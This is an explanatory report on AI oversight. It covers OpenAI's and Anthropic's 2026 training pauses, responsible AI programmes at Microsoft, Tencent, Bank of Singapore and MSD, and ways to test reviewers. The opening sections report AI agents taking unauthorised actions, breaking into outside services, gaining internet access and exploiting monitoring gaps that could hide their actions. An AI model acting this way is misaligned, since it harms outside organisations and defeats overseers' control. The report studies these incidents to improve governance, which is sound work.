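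About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Two incidents that came to light in late July prompted the decision. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

OpenAI paused again in September, after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the discovery to 20 September. This pause was wider than the first, covering both the training and the internal use of the company's most capable models. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's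 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It now trains its frontier models without internet access, on stored copies of web pages.

### Working authority, or a response to harm?

The trade publication Forkast called the August pause "an operational decision triggered by an internal risk threshold", rather than a gesture. Astra is the best support for this, since OpenAI slowed that model because of what it might do. The September pause also suggests that the authority to stop worked quickly, since OpenAI stopped on the day it found the problem, if the dates are right. Stopping also carried a commercial risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing for expected stock-market listings. A delayed model could put a developer behind its rival while investors were watching.

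On a less favourable reading, the companies stopped only after their systems had done harm. OpenAI paused training in August, after its models had broken into at least five outside services, and Anthropic's pause also followed incidents. In the Medicare portal case, having the authority to stop made no difference because nobody at OpenAI noticed the intrusion for nearly eight weeks. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Activity on that scale suggests that OpenAI could have found earlier signs but was not looking closely enough.

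Both readings are partly right. Somebody at each company could evidently stop expensive work for days or weeks, which is more than many organisations could show. But in every case except Astra's, the pause followed an alarming event, so we learn little from the pauses about whether either company would act on a weaker warning. The pauses also tested only part of what a stop requires. Pausing training does not leave customers waiting for an answer, and OpenAI's staff could presumably manage for 11 days with older models or none. It would be much harder to stop a product that millions of people rely on, or to pause for a year.

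Whoever decides to end a pause also faces the same commercial pressure. OpenAI restarted after passing tests that it had run itself. It said that it had found no route to the internet that its agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Until outside auditors do, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account.

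### Competitors and the promise to pause

OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of more powerful models, had committed it to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

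Anthropic's explanation was that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, it would fall behind, and developers with weaker precautions would build the most powerful systems. If those systems endanger everyone, the pause could leave the world less safe, even though it made one company's models safer. The argument is reasonable for a long pause. If Anthropic had no idea how to control a model and stopped for two years, its rivals would be unlikely to wait.

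This argument is weaker for a pause of a few weeks, since both companies paused in the summer and stayed in the race. It also weakens the promise to stop when that promise is most needed, which is when a developer has strong reasons to continue, nearly always because a rival is close behind. If every developer makes the same argument about the others, none of them stops, even though all might have preferred a general pause. Anthropic can reply that a promise it would break under pressure is worth little and that admitting this is more honest. Its summer pause shows that a company can stop without having promised to. But outsiders could have held Anthropic to the old commitment, and now they can only hope that it will use its discretion well.

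This reasoning would be much weaker if the retailer's directors used it to refuse to stop their agent because a rival shop pays refunds instantly. Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that a rival's unsafe system threatens everyone, including the customers of the company that paused. Another shop's careless refund agent doesn't harm this retailer's customers, so the directors' remaining reason not to stop their own agent would be lost sales, which they should weigh against the money it is wrongly keeping.

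## How organisations assign oversight, and how to tell whether it works

The retailer's supervisor can stop the refund agent for a day only if somebody has already given her that authority. Otherwise she will lose time looking for a manager who is willing to decide. A responsible AI programme settles such questions in advance, usually with a register of systems, an owner for each system, risk tiers, a review before release, monitoring afterwards and a route to senior decision-makers.

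### The parts of a programme

The register lists the AI systems a company uses, with the purpose, supplier, data and permissions of each. The retailer could use a spreadsheet, but would struggle to keep it complete because a supplier can add an agent to the accounting software in a routine update. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls the spread of agents without central management "agent sprawl". It recommends that one central system give every agent an identity tied to a person or department. If the retailer's payment system accepted instructions only from agents with such an identity, nobody could use an unregistered agent to issue refunds.

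Each system in the register needs one named owner, even if many people work on it. The professional services firm PwC Singapore, for example, has a system of agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A technology risk team advises on controls, the team that built the system maintains and monitors it, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. The "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure human oversight is in place. At the retailer, the owner would be the manager who sets the refund policy.

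Risk tiers determine how much scrutiny a system or task gets. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, built an agent to handle its own employees' IT requests. Before switching it on, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. IMDA reports the result:

| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
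|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts alone, and a reviewer regularly audits a selection |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | People only |

Teams are tempted to describe a system so that it falls into a lower tier. A system's tier can also go out of date. The retailer might reasonably have put its agent in the lowest tier when it handled 100 requests a day under full human review, but that tier would make no sense at 10,000 a day.

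In a review before release, someone other than the system's builders checks the evidence that it is ready. After release, monitoring shows whether it behaves as expected, and the programme must specify which changes require a new review. IMDA advises companies to define these triggers because the effects of a small change to one agent can spread to others connected to it. The retailer should also make a large rise in volume a trigger. Its managers sent the agent a hundred times as many requests without changing any software, so a rule that covered only software updates would not have required a new review.

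The route to senior decision-makers is for settling disagreements. If the supervisor wants to keep the agent off for a second day and the manager wants it back on, they need to know which director decides, by when, and what happens to the agent in the meantime.

### NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's framework

Companies don't have to invent these parts themselves. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023, is a voluntary guide that divides the work into four functions. Microsoft organises its own programme around them:

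- **Govern** means setting policies and making sure people carry them out.
- **Map** means identifying the risks of a particular system in its particular use.
- **Measure** means assessing those risks and how well the safeguards work.
- **Manage** means reducing the risks to an acceptable level.

For the rural district where the courier keeps bad records, mapping would mean noticing that the agent depends on those records. The retailer would measure the problem by comparing wrong refusals between districts, and manage it by sending that district's disputed cases to a person. Governing would mean giving somebody the job and the budget to do all this. The functions repeat, since monitoring may reveal risks that nobody mapped. The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company can carry out all four functions and still accept more errors than its customers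 would.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation has the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal checks the standard requires, and that it follows them. The certificate covers the management system, not the safety of any product. A certified organisation can still produce a badly designed AI system, although it should have better records of complaints about it.

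Announcements can blur this difference. Microsoft, which helped develop the standard, lists nine products among those with "ISO 42001 certification", including GitHub Copilot and Copilot Health. A hospital or an employer can infer from this only that the company has a documented way of managing the product's risks and that an outsider has examined it. A reader could easily think that an auditor had also tested the health advice.

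Singapore's framework is more specific about agents. It was launched on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

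In the framework, IMDA asks companies to limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and equip users to act responsibly. It separates what makes an agent's mistakes more serious, such as access to sensitive data or the power to take irreversible actions, from what makes them more likely, such as a complex task or exposure to untrusted websites. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent activity is impractical at scale, so it recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions and automated monitoring for the rest.

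Two of IMDA's suggestions need adjusting for the refund agent. IMDA recommends blocking an action by default when the human approver cannot be reached. That is sensible for deleting a database, but for a customer, a blocked refund is much the same as a refused one. The retailer's escalation rule, which pays small claims once a deadline passes, suits refunds better. IMDA also gives an example of how a company could divide responsibilities among its leaders, product teams, cybersecurity staff and the employees who use the agents. The example doesn't make anyone responsible for answering people harmed by an agent's mistake, so the retailer would have to add that role.

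### Microsoft's Standard and its 3,000 reviews a year

Microsoft's programme shows how these parts fit together in a very large company. The company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a Responsible AI Council that meets every quarter and includes vice-presidents from every part of the business. Below the council, division leaders carry out policy, and "champions" in the product groups help with daily questions. The responsible AI leaders also report regularly to a committee of the board.

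More than 80 Microsoft employees from over 30 teams worked on the 2026 revision of the company's Responsible AI Standard. The standard now has core requirements for every AI model, platform and application, and further requirements for particular situations, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft can change the further requirements as risks change without rewriting the whole standard. Its summary of the year, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), gives the example of systems with strong hacking abilities, which get some of the company's most rigorous controls.

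For the first time, the Standard has a chapter on AI applications that Microsoft deploys but other firms develop. A team that wants to use one must check the developer's documentation and consider how the application could go wrong in the planned use, including through foreseeable misuse. The team must also record the risk that remains after its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead, and enter the application in an internal register. The people who supervise the application need training and a way to override or halt it. The retailer could copy most of this chapter, since it also depends on software it did not build.

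Microsoft sends a proposed system for "Sensitive Use" review if it could foreseeably do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, for instance by deciding who gets healthcare first;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble.

A £40 refund would probably meet none of these criteria. But Microsoft sent Copilot Cowork, its office agent, to Sensitive Use review because it can take actions, so the company evidently also considers what an agent could do across many tasks.

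Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases, over 30% of which involved agents or similarly autonomous systems. That is almost a quarter of the just over 1,900 cases it has processed since 2019. During the same 12 months, it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, about ten every working day.

Microsoft's reviewers therefore face a version of the refund clerk's problem. To address this, the company sorts cases automatically. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and software selects the requirements that apply. This saves experts' time for difficult cases, but the outcome depends on answers from people who want to release the product. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to this process, but it doesn't say what share of products those checks moved to a stricter route.

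It is also unclear how thorough the 2,500 reviews were. In its summary, Microsoft describes them as reviews of products and features before release. But in the detailed account, it says teams submitted nearly 2,500 cases "to receive guidance from experts", which could mean anything from a long investigation to a short email.

The most informative number would be how many products the reviewers stopped, delayed or changed. Microsoft's chapter on release reviews doesn't give this number or explain who decides if a reviewer and a product team disagree. It does describe some changes. For example, while testing the image generator MAI-Image-1, a team found that the model sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them. The team made the filter stricter, although this also blocked some harmless images. The team had a good reason for this change, but it came from the team's own testing, so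 it doesn't show what the release reviewers would have done if the team had left the filter alone.

Microsoft disclosed more in 2022, when it named features it had withdrawn or restricted. Customers would learn more about the reviewers' authority from even a short list of refusals, with reasons, than from a total of 3,000 cases.

### Tencent, a private bank and a medicines company

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, assigns oversight of its coding agent, CodeBuddy, to the individual engineers who use it instead of to a central review team. According to IMDA, the agent may read files freely but needs an engineer's approval to change them, and that approval lasts for one session. If the engineer approves a typed command, the approval is permanent for that project or command, although CodeBuddy can ask again if a later version looks suspicious. When a command is complicated, the agent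 explains its effects in plain language.

The explanations should help an engineer who would otherwise approve a line of code she didn't understand. But users or their organisations can relax the approval settings for a project, and the person choosing those settings may be the engineer most annoyed by the requests. Microsoft's figures cover company-wide review and Tencent's example covers one product, so they don't show which company has the stronger programme.

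Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, keeps people much closer to each case. Its staff must establish how wealthy customers acquired their money. AI agents now extract figures from tax returns, company reports and property documents and draft a memo. The agents start only when a predefined process triggers them, and they can't decide whether to accept a customer. People check the figures after the agents have assessed the documents, and they approve the final memo. This much review is practical when each customer matters a great deal to the bank. The risk is automation bias, because a reviewer who starts from a fluent memo may search less carefully for documents that contradict it.

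MSD, a medicines company with 75,000 employees, has a problem more like the retailer's, since it uses many AI products from different suppliers. It sorts agents into five levels by what they can do and how closely people supervise them. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light procedure, those at the middle levels need an impact assessment, and those at higher levels go to specialists for review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD is building software that enforces its rules while agents run, and it will not allow agents at the highest levels until that software is in place. By default, MSD also confines agents inside a supplier's product to that product, so they can't act across the company's other systems. This limit is useful even if nobody at MSD fully understands the agent.

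The three organisations supplied these accounts themselves, to a government that had asked for examples. None reports how many mistakes its reviewers caught or missed. Companies seem more willing to publish savings. Dayos reports that its IT agent cut yearly licensing costs by $121,000. Microsoft's human resources department reports handling 20% more employee enquiries with AI assistance, while its advisers remain responsible for checking each reply. Faster work is a benefit, but it could also result from advisers checking less.

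### What responsible AI staff are able to change

A responsible AI programme can have all the right parts and still give its staff little influence. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed people who did this work in industry. Many described companies that acted mainly under outside pressure, such as press coverage, and relied on employees who did the work on top of their normal jobs.

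*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) reports similar problems among technology workers whose task was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers rewarded measurable progress, which put ethical concerns at a disadvantage, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers depended on. Those who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

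A reviewer who is brought in late can lose influence even if her formal authority is unchanged. Suppose a reviewer at the retailer first sees the refund agent two days before launch, when the company has already told customers to expect instant refunds. She might get a warning message reworded, but she is unlikely to get a redesign that lets customers contest a delivery scan, even if an engineer could have made that change in an afternoon six months earlier.

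Incentives matter for the same reason. If the product manager earns a bonus for launching by June and nothing for reducing the number of customers wrongly refused, a reviewer who asks for a delay is asking him to give up money. The retailer could base part of his bonus on the errors found in an independent sample after launch, but he would then want some influence over how the sample is taken.

Deng and colleagues found in their review that some of this has changed since 2023. Microsoft has tried to involve its experts earlier. A programme it began in 2025 advises teams on new capabilities, such as an agent's long-term memory, before there is a formal policy for them. The company also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. Both changes address problems identified in the interview studies, but the whistleblower policy helps only if employees who use it keep their jobs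 and prospects. Microsoft reports that 99% of employees have completed conduct training that covers responsible AI, but this is little evidence of whether a junior engineer could delay a launch.

Interviews are a good way to learn why staff feel powerless, but they don't reliably show how often an intervention made a product safer. The people interviewed may not know, and successful interventions may leave no trace.

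### Testing whether oversight works

The retailer can test its reviewers more directly by planting errors. Suppose it adds five false cases a day to the 300 large payments that people check, which takes 15 minutes of extra reviewing a day, and ensures that no money moves if a reviewer approves one. If reviewers catch 60 of the 100 errors planted over 20 working days, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used the same method, with one planted command per person.

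A reviewer who rejects every case will catch all the planted errors, so the retailer must also count how many correct decisions she rejects. Planted errors may be too easy to spot or look alike, and reviewers may warn each other about them. Planting errors could also make reviewers more alert than usual, because at an error rate of 1% they would normally see three errors a day and now they see eight. That would be a benefit if the retailer planted errors permanently, but a one-month test could overstate how many errors reviewers catch after it ends. The test also can't show whether reviewers would catch kinds of error that no one thought to plant.

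IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take to respond, because low numbers may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Neither measure reliably shows whether people are reviewing cases properly. A clerk who rejected every hundredth case without reading it could have the same override rate as a perfect reviewer, and a long response time may only mean that the clerk left the case open while doing something else.

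Checking whether overrides were right is more useful than counting them, because two clerks with the same override rate can have opposite effects on the number of errors. If each overrides 30 of the agent's decisions in a month, an independent reviewer can re-examine those decisions without knowing which answer was the agent's. Say the reviewer finds that the first clerk was right 27 times and wrong three times, so her overrides reduced the total by 24 errors. The second was right ten times and wrong 20 times, so hers increased it by ten. This check doesn't cover the errors clerks let through, and a clerk can protect her score by overriding only the most obvious mistakes. Sometimes nobody finds out whether an override was right, for instance when a clerk stops a payment to someone who may or may not have been dishonest.

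The time from a report to a repair shows whether anyone acts on what overseers find. As with the faulty scanners, the clock should start when the fault begins, if the records allow, and stop only when the company has repaid the people affected. An average can leave out the worst cases. If the retailer fixes nine faults in two days each and a tenth has been open for 90 days, its average for completed repairs is still two days. A manager under pressure can also lower the average by closing complaints as soon as he has replied to them. Publishing the age of the oldest unresolved fault would make that harder.

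Fast repairs help little if the same fault returns, so it is useful to track recurrence as well as repair speed. But a fault can stay away by chance. An unrepaired fault that occurs at random about once a month has a 37% chance of not appearing in a given month, and about a 5% chance of not appearing for three months. A team can also hide a recurrence by recording it as a new fault, so someone outside the team should judge whether two faults share a cause.

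Finally, a company can count the releases that reviewers changed or refused. If reviewers have approved 200 proposals in a row without a change, they may have no real authority, or teams may be consulting them early and bringing them only good proposals. A high rate of changes or refusals is also ambiguous, because a company that wanted to look strict could count spelling corrections as changes or submit a few hopeless ideas for rejection. To help tell these possibilities apart, the company can examine the reasons for each change and count the approved systems it later had to withdraw because of a problem the review should have caught.

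Managers usually make a measure less reliable when they attach rewards to it. If the retailer judges its supervisor by how many faults she reports, she will report trivial ones, and if it judges her by how few faults there are, she will stop looking. She has less reason to distort the results of planted-error tests when the retailer uses them to decide how many reviewers it needs rather than whom to dismiss. It also helps if someone who doesn't answer to her manager collects the figures.

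### Internal reviewers and outside checkers

An internal reviewer can attend early meetings, read the engineers' messages and learn how a product really works, but she depends on the company for her salary and promotion. An outside reviewer depends less on the company but usually sees less and often arrives later.

Over the past year, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms on general testing of its AI, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. It also has testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. These testers may well find weaknesses that Microsoft's staff missed, but they examine models and products, so their work doesn't show whether the company's own reviewers can stop a launch. The ISO/IEC 42001 auditors examine the company's procedures but don't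 certify that its products are safe. A programme could satisfy both the testers and the auditors even if its reviewers approved nearly everything.

Evaluators who work inside a company, with access to its systems and staff, could examine that question. METR and Redwood Research's pilot review of OpenAI found weaknesses that no test of the public product would have exposed. But such evaluators rely on the company for access and may lose it after a critical report. Customers should want to know who selected them, what the company may keep from them, whether they can publish without its permission, and who has to act on their findings. If the company decides all of this, the evaluators are closer to internal reviewers, even though someone else employs them.

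A law can protect an outside checker's access better than a company's promise can, but it can't ensure that she asks the right question. If a regulator required an audit of the refund agent's written procedures, the retailer could pass by producing good documents. An audit that also checked a random sample of refusals against the courier's own records would be more expensive, but much harder to pass with paperwork.

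The retailer has few ways to inspect the software firm that built its agent. IMDA advises deployers to ask suppliers how they handle data, and to look for records of what the agent did and which systems it accessed. If the supplier can't provide these, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less to do. A large bank may get what it asks for, but a shop with one small contract will more often have to limit what the agent does.

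### Whether programmes reduce harm

There is little evidence that responsible AI programmes reduce harm. Microsoft's totals show that people carried out reviews, tests and training, and the Singapore case studies show that companies have assigned duties and limited what their AI agents can do. Neither source compares harm with and without a programme, and the interview studies can't. There is better evidence for individual safeguards, such as the automated check that stopped far more planted commands than people did. But results for separate safeguards don't show that a whole programme works equally well.

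Comparing companies by how many incidents they report would be misleading. Those with large programmes tend to have more AI systems and more ways to detect failures, so they may report more incidents than companies that don't check for failures. Comparing one company before and after it starts a programme has a similar problem, because complaints may rise once customers have somewhere to send them.

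The retailer could do better with an experiment. It could apply a new set of checks to half of its refund requests, chosen at random. Reviewers would then read a sample of the decisions from both halves, without knowing which half each case came from. Suppose the checks cut the share of wrong decisions from 1% to 0.5%, and the reviewers recognise 60% of the errors they see. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement by the usual statistical standard, they would need to read about 15,600 cases, or 130 days' work at 120 a day. This is practical for a company that makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a larger one could finish in weeks.

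The method works because refund errors are common and cost little. A developer can't wait for enough catastrophes to compare two ways of preventing them. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as near misses, planted faults and drills in which someone tries to stop the system, and accept much more uncertainty about whether its programme would prevent a catastrophe.
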